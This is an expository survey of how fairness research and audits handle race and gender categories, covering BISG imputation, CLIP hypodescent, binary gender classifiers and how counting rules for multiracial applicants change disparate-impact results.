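**Algorithms that accept only two groups.** Some algorithms for reducing bias accept only two groups, coded 1 and 0. In a paper that Abdu and colleagues quote, the researchers wanted to compare several algorithms, including some with this limit, so they coded the privileged race as 1 and every other race as 0. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a widely known software toolkit, similarly uses the categories White and Non-White for these algorithms.

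Many researchers who use two groups could use more without inventing a new method. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) looked at 26 papers that proposed fairness algorithms and had at least 75 citations each. Sixteen of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, but only seven of those 16 papers reported results for more than one attribute, such as race and sex.

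An algorithm that accepts five races may still require each person to have exactly one. A researcher could use it to add Asian and Hispanic groups but would still need a rule for counting someone who is both Black and White. Wang and colleagues mention at least one method designed for overlapping groups, which could in principle count that person in both. They also point out that some methods that handle many groups weight each group by its size, so the smallest groups, which may need the most protection, have the least influence.

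Most fairness researchers work with data that someone else collected for another purpose. One FAccT paper combined race and ethnicity in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's office stored them that way. Another had no data on race or sex, so it used the first two-valued column in the dataset as a stand-in, which is enough if the goal is only to show that an algorithm runs.

Reusing data can also spread mistakes. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using a popular dataset on German borrowers reported taking each person's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

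The shortage of data is more serious for gender than for race. Many researchers in Ghosh and Wilson's survey said they used two genders because the labelled datasets had only two. A researcher can't identify non-binary people from a column of Ms and Fs, whereas the people who deleted Hispanic defendants from COMPAS had those defendants' records.

Rates for small groups are unstable, so researchers often drop these groups or merge them. One FAccT paper on police monitoring of Twitter users merged its rarer racial categories to make its statistical comparisons more robust. In the COMPAS studies, the omitted groups were always the smaller ones. Simson and colleagues accept that the problem has no easy solution, but they would rather researchers published the figures for small groups with a measure of uncertainty.

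Fairness researchers borrow heavily from US discrimination law. Of the 60 FAccT papers, 27 described race in terms of legal protection, for instance as a "protected class". This vocabulary makes it easy for researchers to treat race, sex and age as interchangeable inputs to the same formula. But the law can't be the source of the Black/White schema, because the 1978 hiring guidelines list more than two races, and people have been able to report more than one race in federal statistics since 1997. Abdu and colleagues conclude that computer scientists' preference for simple, general methods mattered just as much.

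Some researchers choose their categories by copying earlier work. Devinney and colleagues quote one NLP paper in which the researchers "follow the literature and address only binary gender". Another paper assumed two genders to be compatible with existing datasets. Copying also has a practical benefit, because researchers have to show that a new algorithm beats the old ones, and this is simplest if everyone tests on the same groups. Someone who kept all six COMPAS racial categories would find few published results to compare with. The convention can therefore survive even if most researchers would prefer a different one.

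### When two groups are a reasonable choice

Some of the reasons researchers give for their choice of categories are good. Researchers studying discrimination against Black defendants have an obvious reason to compare them with White defendants, given the history of slavery and segregation in the United States. Poor records can also justify broad categories. In one FAccT paper, the researchers checked how consistently a court had recorded race and chose the set of racial categories that caused the fewest contradictions. Finer categories would have put more people in the wrong group, even though they would have looked more inclusive.

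*Bias at the Borderline* argues more generally that nobody can audit gender fairness at scale without some indication of gender. Its authors guess gender from names and admit that the guesses are often wrong. To limit the harm, they publish only group totals and withhold any figure based on fewer than ten papers. An audit like this can still find bias against women, and refusing to run it would not help non-binary authors.

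The arguments for comparing only two groups support narrow conclusions. A Black/White comparison can show that a tool treats Black people worse than White people, but it can't show that the tool is fair to all racial groups. Pinney and colleagues add that a system adjusted to be fair between men and women may reinforce discrimination against non-binary people, whose treatment nobody checked. The arguments are weakest for papers that propose general methods, because those papers have no particular history or court record to justify choosing two groups.

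The NLP researchers who assumed two genders for compatibility wrote that they were not rejecting non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that the choice is still a clear rejection, whatever the reason. This seems harsh as a judgement of the researchers' motives, but either way their paper has no result for non-binary people.

### Mickel's proposal to document racial categories

Mickel proposes that anyone who builds a dataset or model should explain its racial categories in a standard document, which she calls a CIRCSheet. The sheet asks what the categories are, why the developers chose them, and who decided which one each person belongs to. Several questions concern multiracial people directly:

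- Can a person select more than one race or ethnicity?
- Does someone who selects one race and one ethnicity count as multiracial?
- Which category do people with several races go into, and do all of them go into the same one?
- If a person reports both, does ethnicity take priority over race?

Mickel trained a simple model on COMPAS data several times, changing which racial groups it learned from. For example, "non-White" could mean Hispanic defendants alone or Hispanic defendants together with those listed as "Other". Overall accuracy stayed within about one percentage point, but the true positive rate for Hispanic defendants (the share of reoffenders the model correctly identified) ranged from 35.6% to 46.7%.

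The published percentages fit a test group with about 45 Hispanic reoffenders, so that whole range is a difference of roughly five people. The experiment is better evidence that a stable overall figure can hide changes within a group than of how large those changes usually are.

Mickel also filled in a CIRCSheet for COMPAS, and many of her answers were "unclear" or "unknown". She could not say why the county used those six categories, who assigned them, or what happened to people with more than one race. Someone who documents a dataset years later can warn researchers about such gaps but can't fill them. The people who collect the data are much better placed to do so, because they know which questions were on the form and what they did with the answers.

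It is not yet clear whether the sheets would change what researchers do. Mickel developed them in conversation with scholars of race and sociology but did not test whether people who use them choose better categories. She warns that they will do less if developers treat them as one more checklist. Research on gender gives some grounds for this worry. In most of the papers in Ghosh and Wilson's survey that used only two genders, the researchers acknowledged this but did it anyway.

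Still, a CIRCSheet requires more than acknowledging a limitation, as in "We considered only Black and White defendants." If the researchers also wrote that they had counted as Black 40 people who reported both races, another researcher with access to the original answers could count those people differently and see whether the result changed.

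## When race and gender are guessed from names, addresses and faces

An auditor can try different ways of grouping people only if somebody recorded their race and gender. Often nobody did, because the law restricted asking or people didn't answer. Branham, Finegold and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, report that more than 30% of people enrolled through HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance marketplace, gave no race or ethnicity.

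*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether companies should infer people's race when they lack data on it. Supporters say the guesses would help companies find and address discrimination. Sceptics object that the guesses are inaccurate, and some also object to the racial categories themselves. An audit that relies on guessed labels can miss multiracial and non-binary people as a group. The method may have no category for them and give them all some other label, or it may have the category but almost never assign it to the right people.

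### How BISG combines a surname and a neighbourhood

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is widely used to guess race in the United States. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses it to study voters in Los Angeles because California doesn't record race when people register to vote.

BISG starts from two sets of census figures, one on the racial make-up of each common surname and one on where people of each race live. One version comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces fair-lending law in the United States. As the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains, this version sorts people into six categories: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. As on the EEO-1, anyone Hispanic goes in the Hispanic category,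 whatever their race. The formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a race, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of that race, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of that race who live in that area. The sum at the end covers all six categories, so the six probabilities add up to 100%.

The CFPB works through the case of someone called Smith who lives in California. (In practice it uses a much smaller area, usually a census block group.)

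| Category | Share of Smiths | Share of group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.802% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.340% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.433% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.286% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.133% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.067% | 0.8% |

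The products add up to 8.061%, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. Knowing that this person lives in California raises the probability that they are multiracial from 1.6% to 3.5%, because the state has 17.5% of the country's multiracial adults but only 11.9% of all adults.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This fails when relatives who share a name live near each other. Multiracial people are also harder to classify, because a surname often comes from only one parent. The daughter of a Korean man named Kim and a White woman may have the surname Kim, which gives no clue to her mother's race. Even if her surname is Kim-Smith, the CFPB's procedure uses only the first of the two names that appears on the census list, so it would treat her as a Kim.

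People with rare surnames are also left out. The list includes only surnames that at least 100 people have, which together cover about 90% of the population. When the CFPB tested BISG on 216,798 mortgage applications, it had to drop about 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the list.

### Why the multiracial group disappears

BISG gives six probabilities for each person, but many researchers want a single label. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, a study of credit records, assigned each borrower to the group with the highest probability. This rule labels every Smith in the CFPB's example as White, although the probabilities imply that about 166 of every 1,000 are Black and 35 are multiracial.

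The CFPB's mortgage data include applicants' reported race because mortgage lenders, unlike most others, could ask for it. Of the 190,435 applicants left after the exclusions, 741 had reported being multiracial. BISG gave 682 of them, or 92%, a multiracial probability below 10%. None of those 682 could be labeled multiracial, because the label goes to the most probable of six groups, and the highest of six probabilities that add up to 100% must be at least 16.7%. BISG gave 101 applicants a multiracial probability above 50%, but only three of them had reported being multiracial.

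Some auditors assign a label only when its probability reaches a threshold, such as 80%. In the CFPB's data, this rule would label three people as multiracial, all of whom had reported that they were White.

The CFPB's own analyses use the probabilities directly instead of assigning each applicant a label. An applicant named Smith in California then counts as 0.72 of a White person and 0.035 of a multiracial person. This keeps a multiracial row in the table, but the probabilities in that row add up to 2,612 applicants, about three and a half times the 741 who reported being multiracial. Even if each of those 741 had the highest probability in the range the CFPB published for them, together they would contribute only 86 of the 2,612, or about 3%. An approval rate calculated from this row would therefore almost entirely describe other applicants.

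A common measure of accuracy takes one random person who belongs to a group and one who does not, and asks how often the method gives the member the higher probability of belonging. A perfect method scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The CFPB and Branham and colleagues both report it:

| Category | CFPB, mortgage applicants | Branham and colleagues, HealthCare.gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.97 | Above 0.90 |
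| Black | 0.95 | Above 0.90 |
| Hispanic | 0.94 | Above 0.90 |
| White | 0.94 | Above 0.90 |
| Multiracial | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The HealthCare.gov study used first names as well as surnames, but its multiracial score was no better. In the CFPB's test, surname alone scored slightly higher for multiracial people, at 0.71, than surname and neighbourhood together. Branham and colleagues also adjusted their probabilities to match the racial mix that other enrollees had reported. An adjustment like this can correct the estimated size of the multiracial group, but an auditor still can't use it to identify who belongs in the group.

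Some researchers leave multiracial people out. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* calculated a "more than one race" probability for each worker but reported no results for that group, because earlier studies had found the estimates unreliable. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) built its own table of names with only the four largest groups, which allowed it to use far more data. Leaving out a figure that is mostly noise is better than publishing it, but readers of either study learn nothing about multiracial people.

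Newer versions of the method may not help identify multiracial people. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the detailed surname tables with a simple list of surnames for each group, which lets researchers guess ethnicity in countries that publish no such tables. It was about as accurate as BISG in tests that included voter files from Florida and North Carolina. But it is unclear which surnames would go on a list for multiracial people.

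### How guessed race distorts a regression

Many fair-lending audits use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much more each group pays than White customers, often after allowing for factors such as age. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (March 2026) examined what happens when an auditor treats guessed race as real in the regression. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, guessed each voter's race from their name and address, and assigned the most likely label. They then matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums.

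The study has no multiracial category, so any multiracial voters are presumably among its "Others". Of 54,639 voters in that group, the method labelled 7,327 correctly, or 13%, and labelled 22,671 as White. It also put many people into "Others" who didn't belong there:

| Reported race of those labelled "Others" | Voters | True gap in monthly premium from White voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 12,737 | $0 |
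| Black | 10,060 | $2.66 |
| Others | 7,327 | $2.53 |
| Asian | 4,089 | $2.04 |
| Hispanic | 2,496 | $3.55 |

Xin and colleagues prove that, apart from random noise, the estimate for a guessed group is a weighted average of the true figures for everyone placed in it. Here the average is $1.70. The guessed White group also contains people of other races, who raise its average by $0.37. The gap between the two guessed groups is therefore $1.33, about half the true $2.53. White people are the majority in this data and have the lowest premiums, so mixing them into the other groups shrinks every gap.

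But when the researchers ran the regression on the actual premiums, the gap for "Others" was $2.93, which is too large. They link this to the method making more mistakes in areas where one race predominates. Those areas also have unusual premiums, so the wrong labels partly reflect where people live. Once the researchers allowed for age and gender, the gap based on guessed race was $1.77 and the true gap was $1.76, even though four in five people in the guessed group belonged to another group. The errors seem to have cancelled out, but an auditor without the true answers could not know whether they had.

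This data is a hard test for the method, which estimates race partly from location. The premiums were averages for a standard driver, so they varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. The distortion might be smaller for an outcome that depends less on where people live.

Xin and colleagues recommend using such audits to look for problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest having a trusted third party hold people's own answers and run the comparison without passing the answers to the company. This would have a further advantage for multiracial people, who could report two races instead of being assigned the single most likely one.

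### Do face datasets agree on race?

Software can also guess race from a photograph. It usually learns from a dataset in which annotators gave each face one racial label, so the label records perceived race. In 2021, *One Label, One Billion Faces* tested whether the labels Black, White, Asian and South Asian were applied in the same way across four such datasets. The two researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and compared the labels the classifiers gave to the same faces.

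On unseen faces from its own dataset, each classifier matched between 81% and 93% of the annotators' labels. On the other three datasets, the average was between 72% and 81%. The researchers also measured how closely the four classifiers agreed with one another, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The score was 0.78 for faces labelled Black and 0.62 for faces labelled White.

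To check whether the disagreement arose because each dataset had too few faces, the researchers split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each part. In three of the four datasets, these three classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, although each was trained on only a third of the faces. This suggests that annotators of different datasets followed different rules.

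The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on photographs of Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) but poorly on Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). These scores are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, but they fit the researchers' view that the datasets contain stereotypes of each race and that people who don't match a stereotype get inconsistent labels.

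The study didn't test people known to be multiracial, and none of its four labels is for them. But the classifiers persistently disagreed about particular people, across many photographs of the same person. An applicant who is Black and White could well be one of these people. Two auditors using different software could then put the same applicant in different groups.

### Hypodescent in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model it released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP measures how closely an image matches a piece of text, so a user can classify an image by writing any set of labels and taking the closest match. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP for hypodescent, the tendency to assign people of mixed ancestry to the parent group with lower social status. The one-drop rule is the best-known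 example of hypodescent.

The researchers used photographs of people who had identified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. Image-generating software blended a minority face into a White face of the same sex, in steps of 5%. For each pairing they made 1,000 such series, then checked whether each image was closer to the minority label (such as "a photo of a Black person") or to the White one. The table gives the percentage of images closer to the minority label:

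| Pairing | Women, 50% minority face | Women, 25% minority face | Men, 50% minority face | Men, 25% minority face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian and White | 89.1 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino and White | 75.8 | 50.3 | 45.2 | 19.9 |
| Black and White | 69.7 | 18.6 | 53.8 | 10.8 |

The effect was large for women. Even when a woman's face was only a quarter Asian, CLIP matched it to the Asian label slightly more than half the time. The effect was slight for Black and White men and absent for the other men. Experiments on people also found hypodescent, but it was stronger for men's faces than for women's. An auditor therefore can't assume that CLIP's labels match how human observers would perceive an applicant.

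Part of the result may reflect a broader tendency to match fewer faces to the White label. In an earlier test by CLIP's developers, the model matched 58% of people whom annotators had labelled White to that label, and 91% of people in the other groups to theirs. Wolfe and colleagues argue that CLIP treats White as the default. Across a series, the match with the minority label rose and fell with the blend, while the match with the White label hardly changed and closely followed the match with the label "person".

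The main test also forced a choice between two races. When the researchers added labels for mixed ancestry, "mixed race" was on average the closest match for the middle images of Black and White men. CLIP might therefore assign that label if an auditor offered it, but whether it would assign it to the right people is less clear. If CLIP were detecting a mixture, the label should have matched the half-and-half image best, and it didn't. The faces were also computer-made blends, and real multiracial people don't necessarily look like the midpoint of two photographs.

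The experiment covered one version of CLIP, and no one appears to have repeated it on newer image models by December 2026. The closest later study, *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), found that a range of CLIP models had learned human-like biases about faces, for instance about who looks trustworthy. Hypodescent could therefore plausibly persist in later models, but the 2022 percentages are weak evidence of its size today.

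### Classifiers with two genders

A classifier that can output only "male" or "female" mislabels every non-binary person. Better photographs or more training data can't fix this, because neither label is correct. These errors barely lower the usual accuracy figures. If 10 people in 1,000 are non-binary and the classifier labels everyone else correctly, it is 99% accurate. If the test data include only men and women, its measured accuracy is 100%.

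Quaresmini cites a 2019 study of face-analysis services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the services labelled 98% of women and men correctly, 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. None of the four could label a non-binary person correctly. An audit cannot measure how non-binary people fare if it infers gender with a tool that never identifies them, though Dong and Wang defend gender imputation for some measurements.

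Other software guesses an author's gender from text. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, tested three such tools on 660,000 comments from Reddit and about 2 million posts from Tumblr. The tools were right about half the time for men and women. None had a non-binary label, though Readable had a "neutral" one. On comments by non-binary authors, Readable chose "neutral" for 17–18%, and uClassify labelled more than 91% female.

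The researchers conclude that the tools reinforce a stereotype of non-binary people as feminine. uClassify's results have a simpler explanation, since it also labelled about 87% of men's Reddit comments female. An audit that relied on uClassify would still count almost all non-binary authors as women.

### Adding a third label

Jaiswal and colleagues then trained a classifier with three labels: male, female and non-binary. They built it from BERT, an older language model, and tested several combinations of training and test data:

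| Trained on | Tested on | Correct, all authors | Correct, non-binary authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Reddit | 84% | 93% |
| Tumblr | Tumblr | 67% | 66% |
| Tumblr, then 5,000 Reddit comments per gender | Reddit | 77% | 90% |
| Tumblr | Reddit | 38% | 75% |
| Reddit | Tumblr | 37% | 33% |

Jaiswal and colleagues emphasise the 90% figure, which shows that a third label is technically easy to add. But the classifier trained on Reddit identified non-binary authors on Tumblr no better than a random choice among three labels. The 2023 version of ChatGPT showed a similar gap on a small sample, identifying 88% of the non-binary authors on Reddit and 48% on Tumblr.

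The way the researchers labelled the Reddit data may explain much of this. Only about a fifth of the comments came from people who had stated their gender. For the rest, the researchers assumed that anyone who commented in a forum for non-binary people was non-binary. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise topics discussed in those forums, such as pronouns. Those topics are unlikely to come up in a non-binary accountant's cover letter.

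Even an accurate classifier would work poorly in a real audit, because non-binary people made up 27% of the Reddit data but are a tiny share of most populations. If 140 of 100,000 applicants were non-binary, the share that Canada's census found, a classifier that identified 90% of them would find 126. If it also mislabelled 1% of the men and women as non-binary, it would add about 1,000 people to the group. Roughly nine in ten people in the "non-binary" group would then be men or women, and the group's selection rate would mostly reflect how often those men and women were selected.

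### Letting people correct the guess

Quaresmini's 2025 proposal, "Fairness through Feedback", would let users overrule software that guesses their gender from a photograph. The program shows its guess to the user, who can accept it or enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary" instead. The program would be trained on a dataset that contains only men and women, so at first it would be wrong about every non-binary person. Users could volunteer their photographs and corrections to improve it. The proposal includes a prototype but no measured results.

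Quaresmini raises the obvious objection that the company could simply ask people their gender. She accepts that feedback makes the software less automatic, but thinks this is worthwhile because it lets people define themselves. That answer is reasonable for a company that is going to use gender recognition anyway, but much weaker for an auditor, who gains nothing from showing applicants a guess before asking them. If the auditor has only old records, nobody is available to correct the guess.

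Quaresmini would also bar using the software to decide who gets a service or an advantage. For example, a ticket machine that offers women a discount could refuse it to a trans woman because it has labelled her a man. Under this ban, users would have little reason to give a false answer, because they would gain nothing from it.

The default could still undo much of the benefit, because the program keeps its own label if the user enters nothing within five seconds. A non-binary person who misses the prompt, or who doesn't want to tell a company their gender, would go into the data as a man or a woman, and it would look to an auditor as if they had confirmed that label.

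## How the counting rule changes an audit's result

Even an auditor who has everyone's self-reported race must decide where to count someone who ticked two races. That choice can determine whether a hiring tool passes the four-fifths rule, even though the tool selects the same people either way.

Suppose an employer's screening tool has processed 650 applicants, who could tick as many races as they liked:

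| Boxes ticked | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White only | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Black only | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Black and White | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Every multiracial applicant in this example is both Black and White, and the tool selects these applicants least often. Whether an audit shows this disparity depends on its counting rule.

### Seven counting rules

An auditor can exclude multiracial applicants or treat them as a separate group with its own rate. The auditor can also merge them into one of the existing groups, count them in both, or split each person between the two. Finally, the auditor can reassign each person to the group whose members they most resemble in other respects, such as education and experience.

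In the formulas below, capital letters are the numbers of people who applied, and lowercase letters are the numbers selected. B and b are for people who ticked only Black, W and w for those who ticked only White, and M and m for those who ticked both.

| Counting rule | Black selection rate | White selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude | b ÷ B | w ÷ W |
| Stand alone (multiracial rate: m ÷ M) | b ÷ B | w ÷ W |
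| Merge into the minority group | (b + m) ÷ (B + M) | w ÷ W |
| Merge into the majority group | b ÷ B | (w + m) ÷ (W + M) |
| Count in every group that applies | (b + m) ÷ (B + M) | (w + m) ÷ (W + M) |
| Split fractionally | (b + ½m) ÷ (B + ½M) | (w + ½m) ÷ (W + ½M) |
| Reassign to the most similar group | (b + m₁) ÷ (B + M₁) | (w + m₂) ÷ (W + M₂) |

In the last row, M₁ is the number of multiracial applicants who most resemble Black applicants, and M₂ is the number who most resemble White applicants.

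Splitting gives everyone a total weight of one, so a person who ticked three races would add a third to each group. Counting people in every group they belong to gives them full weight in each one. The two groups in this example then add up to 700, although only 650 people applied.

The same formulas work for gender, with women and men in place of Black and White applicants and non-binary applicants as M. Australia randomly assigned about half of the people who chose "non-binary sex" to each group, so its method came close to the fractional rule.

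### One tool under each rule

The first six rules give these results:

| Counting rule | Black rate | White rate | Black impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude | 42.0% | 50.0% | 0.84 | Passes |
| Stand alone | 42.0% | 50.0% | 0.84 | Fails: multiracial ratio is 0.60 |
| Merge into Black | 38.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | Fails |
| Merge into White | 42.0% | 48.2% | 0.87 | Passes |
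| Count in both | 38.0% | 48.2% | 0.79 | Fails |
| Split in half | 39.6% | 49.0% | 0.81 | Passes |

A merged group's rate is the average of its parts' rates, weighted by size. Merging the multiracial applicants into the Black group therefore lowers the Black rate from 42% to 38%. Merging them into the White group lowers the White rate instead, which makes the tool look fairer to Black applicants than it does when multiracial applicants are left out.

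Counting the 50 multiracial applicants in both groups lowers the Black rate by four percentage points and the White rate by less than two. The Black rate falls more because these applicants are a third of everyone who ticked Black but only an eleventh of everyone who ticked White.

The audit's result can depend on a single selection. The tool selects 50% of White applicants, so it must select 60 of the 150 people in the merged Black group to reach a ratio of 0.80. It selects 42 Black applicants, so it passes if it also selects 18 of the 50 multiracial applicants and fails if it selects 17.

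The result of reassignment depends on which applicants resemble which group. If the 15 selected multiracial applicants all resembled White applicants and the 35 rejected ones all resembled Black applicants, the Black ratio would be 0.60. In the opposite case, Black applicants would have a higher selection rate than White ones. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor could get quite different results by changing the definition of similarity. There are also five times as many White applicants as Black ones, so the closest match for a person who resembled both groups equally would usually be a White applicant.

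The four-fifths rule serves here only as a familiar threshold, and the arithmetic would be the same with any other. The rule's legal standing has weakened. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the guidelines behind it from its own hiring regulations, after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion dated June 9, 2026.

### When merging hides a disparity

Now suppose the tool favours multiracial applicants. It still selects 250 of 500 White applicants, but it selects 38 of 100 Black applicants and 27 of 50 multiracial ones. If the auditor excludes the multiracial applicants, the Black ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails. If the auditor merges them into the Black group, the group's rate rises to 43.3% and the ratio to 0.87. The tool now passes, and a reader can't see that it selects people who ticked only Black far less often than anyone else.

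The table compares the lowest impact ratio that each rule produces in the two cases:

| Counting rule | Multiracial rate 30% | Multiracial rate 54% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Stand alone | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Merge into Black | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Merge into White | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Count in both | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Split in half | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The tool fails in both cases only under the stand-alone rule and passes in both only under the half split. In either case, an employer who wanted to pass could choose a rule that gave that result, which is the danger Abdu and colleagues warned of.

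The stand-alone rule is the strictest here because, under the other five rules in the table, each published rate is either the rate of one of the three original groups or an average of such rates. An average can't fall outside the range of the rates it combines, so these rules can never show a wider gap than the stand-alone rule does. Reassignment is an exception because it splits up the multiracial group and can put the selected people in one group and the rejected people in another.

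The same reasoning applies to audits that measure differences instead of ratios. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) compares every pair of groups and reports the largest difference and which group the algorithm favours. In the first case, the largest difference is 8 percentage points without the multiracial applicants and 20 with them as a separate group. Adding a group can widen the largest difference but can't narrow it.

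A stand-alone group can also change the other groups' results. Impact ratios compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, which in the second case is the multiracial group's 54%. The White ratio therefore falls from 1.00 to 0.93 and the Black ratio from 0.76 to 0.70.

This can even reverse the result for a group whose treatment hasn't changed. If the tool selected 42 of the 100 Black applicants, as in the first case, and 27 of the 50 multiracial applicants, the Black ratio would be 0.84 against White applicants but 0.78 against multiracial applicants. Whether the tool passed for Black applicants would then depend on the selection rate of 50 multiracial applicants, which is a small group to rely on. An auditor can reduce the confusion by publishing the selection rates, naming the reference group, and also giving the ratio to White applicants.

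### The US federal rule of 2000

After the government began to let people mark several races, civil-rights agencies needed a counting rule. OMB's *Guidance on Aggregation and Allocation of Data on Race* (2000), also known as Bulletin 00-02, gave them one:

- A person who reported one race counted in that race.
- A person who reported White and one minority race counted in the minority race.
- A person who reported two or more minority races counted, if someone had filed a complaint, in the race on which the complainant said the discrimination was based.
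- In a wider investigation of disparate impact or discriminatory patterns, the agency analysed the data several times, allocating such people to each of their minority races in turn.

The bulletin avoided both fractional and double counting. It also left agencies free to use more detailed data.

Under this rule, the agency would have merged the Black-and-White applicants into the Black group. It would have found a ratio of 0.76 in the first case and caught the problem. In the second case it would have found 0.87 and missed the disparity unless it had looked at the more detailed data.

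The instruction to try several allocations can produce conflicting results. Suppose White applicants have a selection rate of 50%, and the tool selects 42 of 100 applicants who are only Black, 48 of 100 who are only Asian, and 10 of 40 who are both. If the agency counts those 40 people as Black, the Black ratio is 0.74 and the tool fails. If it counts them as Asian, the Asian ratio is 0.83, the Black ratio is 0.84, and the tool passes. The bulletin did not specify what an agency should conclude when the allocations gave different results. An investigator who runs both calculations at least learns that the result depends on the counting rule.

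The bulletin no longer applies. OMB (2024) rescinded it in the notice that introduced the current race and ethnicity standard, and put no new allocation rule for enforcement in its place. The three ways of presenting data that the notice encourages would give these results in the first case:

| Method of presentation | Treatment of Black-and-White applicants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone or in combination | Counted in both groups | Black ratio 0.79 |
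| Most frequent combinations | Own row, "Black or African American and White" | Black ratio 0.84, Black-and-White ratio 0.60 |
| Combined multiracial group | One row with all other multiracial people | Same as above, because no one has another combination |

OMB recommends the first method for capturing everyone who might face a particular experience, such as discrimination. It acknowledges that a single multiracial row often hides who is in it, and wants agencies to use such a row only alongside one of the other methods. An agency that must combine small categories should also label the row with their names rather than "other".

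The notice requires agencies to apply one approach to all the categories in a table. The old rule seems to break this requirement, because it counted a Black-and-White person in the Black group but not the White one. Counting anyone Hispanic as Hispanic only, a common practice in civil-rights reporting that the EEO-1 also follows, seems to break it too. OMB says its earlier standard never required that practice. OMB can still grant exceptions for programmes that focus on a particular group.

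These requirements bind federal agencies, but researchers can still mix rules. *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods* (2024), which examines the fairness of COVID-19 prediction models, counts Black and Asian residents "alone or in combination" but counts people as White only if they are non-Hispanic and White alone. For someone who is Black and White, this has the same effect as the old federal rule. Someone who is Black and Asian is counted in both groups.

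The study then gives each county a single racial label, which adds another choice. In its example, a county that is 40% White, 30% Black and 30% Hispanic is labeled "Non-White" if a group needs a majority to set the label, and "White" if it only needs to be the largest group.

An auditor can compare counting rules only if the data still show which boxes people ticked. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, uses a census-based income dataset with a "Two or more" category. Its test set has 1,569 people in that category, almost as many as the 1,716 who are Black. An auditor with only these labels could exclude the 1,569 or report them separately, but couldn't merge them into the Black group or count them in several groups, because the label doesn't show which races each person reported.

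### An experiment with "Other"

In the worked example, the counting rule affects only how the auditor measures the result. A developer faces a similar choice earlier, when training a model, and that choice can change the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with data on Californians from a 2018 census survey.

They took people in the racial category "Other" and trained models in three ways:

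- **Separate:** "Other" was a group of its own.
- **Redistribute:** Each person in "Other" went into the racial group of the person whose remaining data were most similar.
- **Ignore:** The researchers left "Other" out of the training data.

They tried each approach with an ordinary neural network and five algorithms designed to improve fairness, then compared how well the models predicted outcomes for people in "Other". When the models predicted employment, treating "Other" as a separate group often worked best. When they predicted income, no approach was best in every case, and two of the fairness algorithms did better with redistribution. Two other algorithms couldn't make predictions for a group missing from their training data, so they were unusable for people in "Other" under "Ignore".

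This experiment tested the "Other" category, not a multiracial one. Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 census in which 97% of the people who checked "Other" as their race also gave their origin as Hispanic. "Other" was therefore a fairly coherent group despite its vague name, which may be why it often worked well on its own. A multiracial category combines many different mixtures, so there is much less reason to expect its members' data to share the same patterns. The researchers also acknowledge that the redistribution result is specific to one measure of similarity.

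In a second experiment, the researchers trained models with Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They always measured fairness by the largest difference in true positive rates across the detailed groups. Training with the most detailed labels did not always give the best result. On a dataset about commuting times, an algorithm trained with two groups did best, reducing the largest difference to about 3 percentage points.

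The researchers suggest this may happen because a model learns accidental patterns from a small group, or because several groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

Wang and colleagues therefore give different advice for training and evaluation. Developers should use their knowledge of the context and test which groups work best in training. Evaluators should generally use the finest groups available, with error bars for small ones, and can also report the larger groups. So an auditor should report results for multiracial people separately, even if the developer had a good reason to merge them into another group for training. Wang and colleagues also urge extreme caution with automatic reassignment, which could assign a non-binary person the wrong gender.

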